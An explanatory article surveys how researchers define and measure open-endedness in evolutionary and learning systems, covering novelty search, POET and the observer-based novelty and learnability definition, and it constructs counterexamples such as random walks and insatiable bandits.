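# Measuring open-endedness, and why open-ended systems tend to stall

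## Open-ended systems and the problem of stalling

Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing new and meaningful things. The usual example is biological evolution; another is human technology. Researchers call the things such a system produces artifacts, which may be organisms, game strategies, training environments or mathematical proofs. The subject developed within artificial life, the field that studies living systems by building imitations of them in software, robots and chemicals. Machine-learning researchers now study it too. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a workshop held in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) loosely define an open-ended evolutionary system as one that can keep producing novel organisms and does not settle into a near-stable state after which nothing fundamentally new appears.

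Computer programs that evolve or learn have so far tended to stop producing anything new. Life on Earth, by contrast, has been producing new forms for about 4 billion years, and *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion microbial species alone. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compares that history to a single run of an algorithm that is still going. According to the same paper, most evolutionary programs run for a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. Even programs designed to produce variety soon run out of new things to find in their search space.

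Some researchers doubt that biological evolution is open-ended, since the fact that it has run for a very long time doesn't show that it will never stall. At the York workshop, Guillaume Beslon conjectured that biology cannot keep producing major transitions forever. In a major transition, separate individuals merge into a new kind of individual, as single cells did in the first animals. Larger individuals live in smaller populations, where a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread to everyone. Even if he is right, the biosphere is still far more open-ended than any existing program.

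### Evolution in a computer

To run evolution in a computer, a programmer starts with a population of candidates. Each has a genotype, the description it passes on (a string of bits, a list of numbers, a piece of code), and a phenotype, the result of building or executing that description, such as the body and gait of a simulated robot. The computer copies genotypes with occasional random errors, called mutations. Selection means that some candidates leave more copies than others. In engineering work, the programmer controls selection by writing a fitness function, which scores candidates on a measure such as distance walked. Artificial-life researchers often use no such score. Their digital organisms are self-copying programs that compete for processor time or space, and a variant that copies itself faster crowds out the rest.

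Evolution towards a score has an obvious stopping point, the best score the search can reach. It also discards whatever does not raise the score immediately. A precursor of wings does not help a creature rewarded for walking fast, so the program discards it, along with anything that might have evolved from it. To avoid this problem, Stanley and Lehman developed novelty search, which ignores the score and favours the candidates that behave least like anything earlier in the run. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced robots that walked better, on average, than those bred directly for walking.

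Novelty search eventually stalls too, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk and only so many places to go in a maze. Stanley and colleagues argue that the method lacks a supply of new problems. In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees, for example, began as a solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, but they also made possible a new way of living, that of the giraffe. This can't happen when a programmer fixes the maze in advance.

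### Agents that learn, and where their problems come from

The same limit appears in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limit with a solitaire game on a 19 by 19 grid, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and an agent that has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player is added with white stones, whose territory blocks the first player's, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

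One remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that each prepares the agent for the next. But creating the tasks takes labour comparable to designing video games, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Self-play solves part of this problem. The agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is never far above or below its own level, and each improvement makes the next opponent harder. Self-play is an example of what the same researchers call an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises from the interaction of the learners themselves. They also find this pattern in nature, where early photosynthesizing organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen and changed the conditions that everything else had to adapt to.

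An autocurriculum can keep players changing without giving them new challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that shifts to paper favors a shift to scissors, then to rock, then back to paper. Forgetting can cause similar cycles in more complex games, where old strategies return once new policies lose the ability to beat them. Successful self-play systems therefore tend to keep a large and varied set of old opponents in training.

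Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, raise a deeper objection to self-play in general, which is that the opponent changes but the task does not. In their view, no amount of playing Go will yield a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics. So they let the program generate the environments too. In the simplest case, an environment is a short list of numbers (how rough the ground is, how wide the gaps are), and the program mutates the list to get a new obstacle course. It keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. Such a system can run only "as long as the environment space and available computation will allow", and the programmer has fixed that space by choosing the numbers. If they describe only ground and gaps, for example, the program can never produce a course with a door.

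### How the question developed

Researchers ran the first experiments in digital evolution in the 1950s, but open-endedness became a named problem only with artificial life, a field Christopher Langton named in 1986. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to papers by Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996. The typical method in the 1990s was to build a virtual world with some features of the natural one, let creatures or programs evolve in it, and see how long it kept producing anything. The best-known examples are Ray's Tierra and its successor Avida, both populations of self-copying code. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed the first widely used measurements, called activity statistics, which track how long the components of a system persist and spread. By 1999 stalling was part of the definition. Tim Taylor described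 an open-ended system as one whose components keep evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position.

In *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2000) listed fourteen problems for the field. The sixth was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. As part of that problem, they asked whether digital systems have the same potential for evolutionary innovation as physical ones, and noted that many thought existing digital life fell far short. They considered significant progress possible on at least the first ten problems within a decade. In 2019 Packard and colleagues, four of whom had helped to write the list, concluded that artificial-life models still could not reach biology's degree of open-endedness and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

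The 2017 essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros brought the question to a wider audience. They called open-endedness a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of, and argued that it need not involve simulating a miniature Earth. An open-ended process might instead produce buildings, music or neural networks. They also linked open-endedness to artificial intelligence, because the only process known to have produced human intelligence was open-ended. In 2019, Stanley, Lehman and two coauthors applied the idea to reinforcement learning with POET.

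In 2024, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the strongest claim so far in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They noted that large language models learn from a fixed stock of human data, which may soon run short. They argued that a system must at some point start creating and testing its own knowledge, and keep doing so, if it is to surpass people across a wide range of tasks. They defined a system as open-ended if the artifacts it produces remain both novel and learnable to an observer. They also argued that the ingredients for such a system were now in place, because models trained on human writing have absorbed much of what people find interesting.

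Artificial-life researchers were more cautious that year. Soros and colleagues judged the challenge nowhere near fully solved. More recently, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents living in a shared world, attributes the frequent stalls of classical systems to thin substrates, which are worlds of simple physics or grid cells with little meaning for evolution to build on. This is a hypothesis, and a fairly hopeful one, because it implies that a richer medium would help.

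### Why anyone needs a measure

Every run of a program is finite, so researchers can't observe endlessness and must infer from a limited record how the run would have continued. The history of life shows how hard that is. Multicellular organisms began to spread about a billion years ago, but most major animal groups appeared only some 500 million years later, in the Cambrian explosion. An observer with a few million years of data from the period in between might well have reported a plateau.

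Whether a system is slow or stalled determines whether it needs more computer time or a new design. At York, Nathaniel Virgo suggested that open-ended evolution in software might only require larger search spaces, larger populations, weaker selection, less trivial fitness functions and longer runs. Stanley and colleagues think these systems need to generate new kinds of problem, which more computation will not make them do. A curve showing whether novelty was still growing, and how fast, would provide at least some evidence on this dispute, whereas finding the latest artifacts dull does not.

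A measure must also distinguish production from noise. A novelty search that has exhausted a maze can keep generating jittery trajectories almost forever, all different but none interesting. Arend Hintze made the same point with a very simple system that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much alike. Counting only useful novelties helps, but it is not enough. Alastair Channon's counterexample is a population of bit strings in a setting that favours longer strings. Each added bit is a new adaptation, so the supply never runs out, yet the result does not resemble a biosphere.

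Researchers now agree more on what characterizes an open-ended system. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report a good degree of consensus on two hallmarks, the continued generation of adaptive novelty and the continued growth of complexity. Researchers agree less on the mechanisms behind these hallmarks, and they still have few exemplary systems for testing a measure.

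### A stalled system, a saturated measure, a bored observer

When someone reports that an open-ended system has stopped, the system may have stopped producing new artifacts, the measure may have stopped rising, or the person watching may have stopped noticing anything new, and one of these can happen without the others.

Sometimes the artifacts really do stop changing in meaningful ways. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a vast, automatically ordered set of tasks in a simulated 3D world, showed new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network. A system that generates its own problems can stall because the problems stop growing more complex, or because the agents stay at a poor level and fail at problems they could in principle solve.

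A measure of open-endedness can level off while the system keeps producing new things. To gather statistics, a researcher must first decide what counts as a component, such as a gene or a species. David Ackley objected at York that this choice hides the most important events. If the components merge into larger individuals, a count of the old components will miss the new ones. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a grid-based simulation, discusses a more general version of this concern from Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who argue that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure fixed in advance. They propose starting with generic measures and then devising new ones for whatever the particular system has produced. Hughes and colleagues think the problem is less serious and that an observer who keeps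 learning can still measure open-endedness.

The opposite error is also possible, because researchers often define a huge space of possible entities and start the population in one small corner of it. The measure then rises as long as unexplored space remains, so a run that ends before that space runs out looks open-ended.

Observers also have limits. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. The articles stay novel, and each makes later ones easier to follow, until the reader's memory is full. The reader then forgets what a derivative is before reaching the chain rule, and the sequence stops making sense even though the articles haven't changed.

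Channon's artificial world Geb, in which simulated creatures evolve by competing with one another, is hard to assess. Bedau's activity statistics place it in their highest class, unbounded evolution. Yet Channon reported that the evolved behaviours become harder to see as a run goes on, and Stanley and colleagues remark that observers saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of note. The high classification may reflect something trivial, or the creatures may have been doing things that no human could make out. Stanley and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but they also doubt that anyone can judge innovation without a point of view. For example, gears on a bicycle are an advance only where there are hills and somebody wants to climb them.

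## Open-endedness as novelty an observer can learn

If nobody can judge innovation without a point of view, a definition can at least state whose it uses. Hughes and colleagues use that of an observer, a person or program that watches a system and tries to predict what it will produce. Their definition requires the system's artifacts to stay novel and learnable to this observer. It formalises a remark by Lisa Soros that people watching an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

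Their everyday example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. The student finds the work novel if, given what they know now, there is always a later paper that would surprise them more. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics would struggle to predict Maxwell's equations, struggle more with quantum mechanics, and have no chance with modern particle physics. The student finds the work learnable if reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

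### The two conditions

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. By time t, the observer has seen the first t artifacts and has a statistical model that predicts any later one. When artifact X_T appears, a loss function measures how far the prediction was from it, with a larger loss for a worse prediction. Hughes and colleagues write this loss as ℓ(t, T), where t is when the observer's knowledge stops and T is when the artifact appears. Because chance may affect the artifacts, the conditions use the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which an experimenter could estimate by averaging over identical copies of the system.

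With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the observer would find harder to predict. The loss can fall for a while, as long as a higher value eventually follows.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

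A system is learnable if watching more of its history makes an observer better, on average, at predicting any given artifact still to come. This test varies the length of the history for a fixed artifact, whereas the test for novelty fixes the history and considers artifacts further in the future.

Neither formula measures whether the artifacts are interesting, so Hughes and colleagues build that into the loss. A research student cares about a paper's method, not its font, so the student's loss should count only errors about the method. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others that satisfy both conditions, and credit the system with them.

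Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and learns from them. An alien who already knows far more about flight understands the designs but isn't surprised by any of them, so only the student finds the system open-ended.

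It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended with time horizon τ if it is open-ended for times t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if it stays so however large τ becomes. AdA is finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about a month. (Taken literally, the finite version must let T′ fall beyond the horizon, since the last artifact before τ has no successor within it.)

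### Noise on a television

The reason for having two conditions comes from work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. An agent can explore without an outside goal if it earns reward whenever its predictions are wrong, because wrong predictions usually mean it has reached somewhere unfamiliar. But random input, such as a screen of static, stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching.

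Burda, Edwards and colleagues built this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward, in the room furthest from the start. Agents with no other reward never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some long runs still succeeded.

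An early remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. Static then earned no reward, because the agent never got better at predicting it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's original reward with his revised one in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same picture, and noisy cells show 200 new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the mean prediction error on the learnable cells was about 7.1 for agents with the original reward and about 2.9 for agents with the revised one.

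Hughes and colleagues apply much the same remedy to an observer's judgement with their learnability condition. They test their definition on two televisions, one of which shows uniform random noise. They call the noise learnable because the observer's model comes steadily closer to the true distribution, but say it is no longer novel once the model has converged. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and learning can't remove it.

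Under the formula, the static stops being novel sooner than this description suggests. Novelty fails from the first frame, because for any fixed history, frame 1,000 is exactly as hard to predict as frame 100. Suppose the observer predicts the brightness of a pixel by averaging the values so far. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error after t frames is σ²(1 + 1/t). The error falls as t grows, so the noise is learnable, but it does not depend on T, the frame being predicted.

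The other television has a remote control that periodically switches it to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may bring novelty, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't generally reduce the loss, so this television fails the learnability requirement.

### AlphaGo, AdA, POET and foundation models

Hughes and colleagues then apply the definition to real systems, with a human as the observer. Their first positive example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose artifacts are the successive policies it produces in training. Expert players find these policies novel because they play winning moves that a professional would be very unlikely to play. Experts can also learn from them, since people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it. Further training then produces policies that beat even these better-prepared players.

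In this argument, the evidence for novelty is that the moves are improbable, and the evidence for learnability is that people win more often. The formulas, however, require the same loss to measure both. Hughes and colleagues don't calculate a loss for any of their examples, so they apply the definition only informally.

For AdA, the observer tries to predict which abilities the agent will show as training proceeds. The agent keeps gaining new ones, and a person can follow the progression because the training process orders tasks by how much the agent can learn from them. For POET, the artifacts are pairs of an agent and an environment. Random mutation makes new environments unpredictable, but each mutation is small, so knowing an environment's ancestry helps the observer predict its features. Hughes and colleagues agree with POET's designers that the fixed space of environments will eventually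 limit the system.

Their negative example is the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a large language model. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. Such an observer will eventually learn the distribution, and from then on the model's output is like the static on the first television. It can look open-ended to a person only because the data cover more than anyone can remember. They note two ways out, and later work has pursued both. Developers can retrain these models on new data, and a search process can keep changing the context that a model's output depends on.

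These verdicts depend on the observer. An oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and measures only how often AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor) wins against it would never find an AlphaZero policy novel. An average player would find the policies novel earlier in training than an expert, but they would eventually become too strange for that player to learn from. A system can also get a positive verdict without having explored the whole game. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

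Other papers already use this definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it, calling it well suited to machine learning but noting that it makes novelty subjective. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, restates both formulas and argues that the method satisfies them.

### Tokens that are merely new

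A year earlier, *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) had also defined open-endedness relative to an observer, but set a weaker condition. Under this definition, a process is open-ended if, for any time t, it later generates a token that is new from the observer's perspective. A token can be anything, including an organism, a goal or a reward function. The observer can be a person with unexplained tastes or an algorithm that measures distances.

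An open-ended process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct tokens, because the definition requires that at least one new token always appears later, however many have already appeared. This means a finite set of goals cannot be enough for open-endedness.

Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that trivial processes meet their definition of open-endedness. An agent whose goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on faces an open-ended problem, and so does one that aims for ever higher speeds that approach but never reach its maximum. They suggest using observers who require tokens to be substantially or interestingly new, or requiring the process to keep generating new spaces of goals instead of new goals within one space. They note that a process could still generate a trivial variety of spaces. They say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't require the agent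 to get better at anything.

Sigaud and colleagues propose judging an agent from a finite run by plotting how many novel goals it has found over time and extrapolating the curve. If the total approaches a constant, the agent isn't open-ended, whereas logarithmic or linear growth suggests that it is.

Hughes and colleagues present their definition as a more precise version of this one, since it specifies that "new" means unpredictable under a model learned from the artifacts so far. Their definition excludes counting, because an observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later number with zero loss, and the novelty condition is not met. But the added precision lets in other trivial systems.

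### Two processes that pass without doing anything new

The following two calculations are not from Hughes and colleagues. Both assume an observer who already knows the rule of the process and makes the best possible prediction, with loss measured as squared error.

The first process is a random walk, in which a coin toss moves a marker one unit left or right along a number line at each step. The artifact is the marker's position. Since left and right are equally likely, the best prediction for a future time T is the position at the current time t, and the expected squared error is exactly T − t. For a fixed history, this loss always rises as T increases, so the walk is novel. For a fixed T, a longer history always lowers the loss, so the walk is also learnable. By the formulas, the walk is therefore infinitely open-ended.

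The second process, unlike the walk, doesn't eventually pass every number on the line. Each new value is half the last one, plus or minus 1 according to a coin toss. If it starts between −2 and 2, it never leaves that range, and in the long run its statistics don't change. The best prediction one step ahead is half the current value, with an expected squared error of 1. Two steps ahead, the error also includes half the effect of the first toss, which adds a quarter. Three steps ahead, it includes a further sixteenth. In general, the loss for a prediction T − t steps ahead is (4/3)(1 − 4^−(T − t)).

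| Steps ahead (T − t) | Independent noise | Random walk | Half the last value, plus or minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.3125 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.328 |
| Limit | 1 | no limit | 1.333 |

The loss in the last column never reaches 1.333, so a later value is always slightly harder to predict than an earlier one, and a longer history always helps. The process therefore meets both conditions, even though it fluctuates within the same narrow range forever. Sigaud and colleagues' definition, which seemed looser, can exclude it, because an observer who reads the values to one decimal place will see at most 41 different ones.

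Both processes pass because the formulas don't distinguish learning how a system works from knowing where it currently is. The observer knows the rule from the start and has nothing more to learn about it. A longer history helps only because it ends closer to the artifact being predicted, just as a forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather better than next week's. Taking the expected loss doesn't solve this, because it turns the noise into a constant when every artifact is equally uncertain, as with the static, but here the uncertainty grows the further ahead the observer predicts.

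The same effect can make the television with the remote control pass both tests. Suppose that each channel shows a single random brightness, and that a coin toss decides at every step whether the channel changes. The further ahead the observer looks, the more likely it is that the channel has changed. The expected squared error follows the same curve as for the wobbling process, σ²(1 − 4^−(T − t)), where σ² is now the variance of brightness between channels.

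These examples weaken two of the paper's verdicts. Its case against foundation models depends on the claim that a distribution can't remain novel once the observer has fully learned it. But the wobbling process remains novel in the formal sense even though its distribution is fully known and unchanging. The claim holds for independent samples, such as separate answers to the same question, but not necessarily for one long text in which each passage depends on the last. The paper's case for POET is that its mutations are random and small, but the steps of a random walk are too. This argument therefore doesn't show that POET did anything more interesting than a random walk, though it may well have.

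### One useless artifact is enough to fail

The definition counts a marker that wanders at random as open-ended, but it excludes nearly everything it was meant to describe. Learnability requires every artifact to strictly improve the prediction of every later one. Suppose a laboratory publishes brilliant papers for a century and once, by accident, prints a page of random digits. Reading that page doesn't help a student predict any later paper, so the expected loss stays the same and the strict inequality fails.

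Evolution would also fail this test for any realistic observer, because observing a new beetle on one island would have to improve predictions of every species that later evolves anywhere on Earth. The random walk passes only because each toss affects every later position.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their notion of learnability is "rather strict". They suggest a version that they call weaker and more practical, which requires only that a longer history be unlikely to make the prediction worse:

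∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ,

where P is a probability and δ is a small number, which might be constant or depend on the times involved. This doesn't help with the page of random digits. If the page leaves the prediction unchanged, the two losses are equal, the probability is 1, and the condition fails for any δ.

The new version is also harder to satisfy because it compares individual losses instead of averages. In the random walk, an observer predicting two steps ahead has a squared error of 0 or 4, with equal probability. After one more toss, the squared error is certain to be 1. The average error falls from 2 to 1, but in half of all cases the error rises from 0 to 1. A small δ therefore excludes the random walk, and a similar calculation excludes the wobbling process. It would also exclude most systems in which one more artifact helps a little and chance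 matters a lot, probably including evolution and research. A condition that allowed some useless artifacts and required improvement on average over long stretches of history would fit the intended examples better.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Hughes and colleagues also state their definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using a code that can draw on everything in the history. For example, a paper that repeats a known method takes few bits to describe to someone who knows the method. Novelty means that, for any fixed history, a later artifact always needs a longer description. Learnability means that a longer history always shortens the description of a given artifact. The idea is close to Schmidhuber's later theory of curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) explains that, in this theory, an agent earns reward according to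 how fast the description of its history shrinks.

The code may lose some detail, as long as the observer can reconstruct each artifact within a set tolerance. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under appropriate conditions.

Those conditions would have to be quite specific. A description has a whole number of bits, so if it gets shorter with every artifact the observer sees, it must lose at least one bit each time. Artifact number 1,000 must therefore take at least 998 bits to describe to an observer who has seen only the first. The random walk fails this test with an efficient code, because after 999 tosses the marker can be in only 1,000 places, and ten bits are enough to identify any of them. The wobbling process also fails, since five bits can specify any value between −2 and 2 to within 0.1.

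A different trivial system, a growing record of coin tosses, is open-ended under the compression version. Let artifact T list the results of the first T tosses of a fair coin. An observer who has read the list up to time t needs only T − t bits to describe the new results. Later lists therefore need more bits, and a longer history reduces the number needed. Measuring in bits requires the artifacts to keep accumulating information, but the information can be worthless.

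### Choosing what to predict

The best defence of the definition is that the observers in these examples are predicting the wrong thing. Most people watching the wobbling process would want to know how it behaves, not its exact next value. A loss that scored only their grasp of the rule linking each value to the last would fall to zero once they had worked out the rule. Neither the wobbling process nor the random walk would then meet the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues intended the loss to pick out what matters to the observer, since they define the interesting parts of an artifact as the features the observer decides are useful to learn about.

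This is a fair reply, but it requires the observer to choose the loss without knowing the system, and the right choice differs from one system to another. For a marker moved by coin tosses, only the rule matters. A biologist already knows the rule of mutation and selection in outline and cares mostly about the equivalent of the marker's position, which is the particular organisms that have evolved. The definition leaves the hardest question, which novelties matter, to the person who picks the loss. A claim that a system is open-ended in this sense therefore means little unless it comes with the loss and the observer, and preferably with the score of a random process on the same loss.

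Hughes and colleagues suggest another repair, which keeps the loss general but subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the loss due to chance, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did for curious agents. This works on both counterexamples because the observer already knows the rule, so all the remaining error comes from chance and subtracting it leaves zero. But it may remove too much in other cases. Hughes and colleagues themselves attribute POET's novelty to random mutation, and much of evolution's novelty has the same source. An observer who discounts everything due to chance could therefore discount evolved novelty such as the giraffe.

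The difficulty remains even with a better observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. Such observers would settle on the same probabilities for the coin tosses as somebody who knew the rule. With squared error as the loss, they would still see a random walk as novel and learnable.

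Hughes and colleagues propose asking people to rate novelty and learnability, using language models as judges, or fitting a statistical model that updates with each artifact. The statistical model would produce values of ℓ(t, T), which an experimenter could plot against t and T. Ratings from people or language models would reflect the rater's own sense of what is interesting, which may be more useful than those values because it would rule out a random walk at once.

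Even with a well-chosen loss, a system can meet the definition without getting better at anything, because the definition concerns what an observer learns about the system. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without ever acquiring the information it needs to perform better.

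## Definitions based on useful information and unbounded complexity

Zhu and Van Roy answer their own objection by dropping the observer and counting the information an agent needs to earn its reward. They work with bandits, problems named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. Each choice gives a reward that depends on chance and on hidden facts about the machine. The agent's actions don't change the machine.

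### The bit-equivalent of a reward

The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about the hidden facts that allows an agent to expect that reward. Suppose a machine has eight levers, one of which pays 1 while the others pay nothing. An agent that knows nothing can pull a lever at random and expect 1/8, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To expect a reward of 1, the agent must know which lever pays, and picking out one of eight equally likely levers takes three bits. With θ for the hidden facts, A for the chosen action and ρ for the expected reward, the definition is

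B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average,

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, a measure of how much the choice of action reveals about the hidden facts.

The agent's expected reward at each step of a run has a bit-equivalent. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grow at least in proportion to T.

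No environment with a finite set of actions can qualify, because the agent can use its knowledge only to pick an action, and specifying one of n actions takes at most log₂ n bits. With 1,024 actions, the limit is 10 bits, however much the agent learns. For example, suppose each action pulls a lever that always pays the same unknown amount between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals a number with infinitely many digits, which is an infinite amount of information, but the agent can use it only to decide which lever to pull.

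Infinitely many levers are not enough either, at least if their average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning about one lever then doesn't help the agent with the others. After T pulls, the agent has tried at most T levers, and specifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits. That is about 20 bits after a million pulls, and doubling the number of pulls adds only one more bit.

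### A bandit that always rewards more learning

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% of the values are positive. At every step, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise.

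Turning on an untested switch loses 1 on average, so an agent that knows nothing about it should leave it off. An agent that knows the switch's value turns it on only if the value is positive. The average gain from a fully known switch is therefore φ(1) − Φ(−1), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. This is 0.2420 − 0.1587, or about 0.083, so an expected reward of 1 takes about 12 known switches, and a reward of 10 takes about 120.

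The agent needs to know only the sign of each value. The signs of 12 switches carry about 7.6 bits, less than 12 because most of them are predictably negative. Zhu and Van Roy prove that any scheme needs at least about 2.9 bits per unit of reward (they write this as 2 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits). So if an agent can keep raising its reward at a steady rate, the bit-equivalent must also rise at a steady rate.

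An agent must explore carefully to raise its reward steadily. Even without noise, trying a new switch once lowers the reward by 1 on average, and the agent needs about 12 further steps to recover that loss by using what it learned. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, draws a plausible set of values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if they were true. In any such draw, about 16% of the untested switches appear to raise the reward, so the agent tries to turn on infinitely many. If it considers only the first M switches, it can never use more than M bits. Zhu and Van Roy therefore let M grow. They divide the run into stretches, each twice as long as the last, and let the agent consider a number of switches proportional to the length of the current stretch. They prove that the average bit-equivalent then grows in proportion to T, and that no agent can make it grow faster.

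This definition ties open-endedness to improvement, but the improvement can become very small. In a variant of the same bandit, an S-shaped curve keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and the environment remains open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy's lower bound implies that raising the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999 takes at least 6.6 more bits, as does raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent that is already almost perfect can therefore keep meeting the criterion forever.

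The agent can also keep learning the same kind of thing, because the thousandth switch presents the same problem as the first. The bandit resembles Channon's ever-longer bit strings in this respect. Zhu and Van Roy measure whether there is always more worth knowing, not whether the agent ever has to learn anything of a new kind.

The theory so far covers only bandits. In Go, a move changes the position, and in evolution, organisms change the conditions their descendants face. Zhu and Van Roy name such changing environments as the next step, so their definition does not yet apply to AlphaGo or POET. The theory would cover these systems if a whole policy were treated as a single action, but then the ceiling on finite sets would apply. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, which gives a ceiling of 16 billion bits. The network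 could therefore never be open-ended in the strict sense, even if no run ever came near that ceiling.

### Why a finite system must repeat itself

A deterministic system with a finite number of states has a similar limit. Its current state determines the next one, so a system with N possible states must return to an earlier state within N steps and then repeat the same loop from then on. A simple example is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. A row of w cells has 2^w states, so a row of ten must repeat a state within 1,024 steps. A row of a hundred could take up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

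On a literal reading, then, no finite deterministic program is open-ended unless something outside it intervenes. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) instead compare part of a system with what that part could have done alone. They divide the system into an "organism" and an "environment" that interact, and the environment can change the organism's update rule. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states or its rules don't repeat within the longest time that an isolated organism of the same size could take to repeat. It shows innovation if no isolated organism under any single fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states.

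Their illustration has six states and two rules. Starting from state 3, either rule alone soon leads to a loop. Switching between the rules can give the sequence 3, 5, 6, 4, 1 and then 5, 6, 4, 1 over and over. Neither rule could have produced this sequence alone, so it is innovative, but it is not unbounded because it starts repeating within six steps. A different pattern of switching visits 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1 and 2 before it enters the loop. This takes more than six steps, so the sequence is unbounded as well as innovative.

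Requiring innovation rules out some trivial cases. A small window on a larger automaton may avoid repeating for a long time because new patterns keep coming in from the sides. Adams and colleagues exclude this case because the same fixed rule governs everything. They tried three ways of varying the rules of cellular automata, and all three could meet both conditions. The best method let the rule depend on the organism's own state, and it was the only one whose results held up as the automata grew larger.

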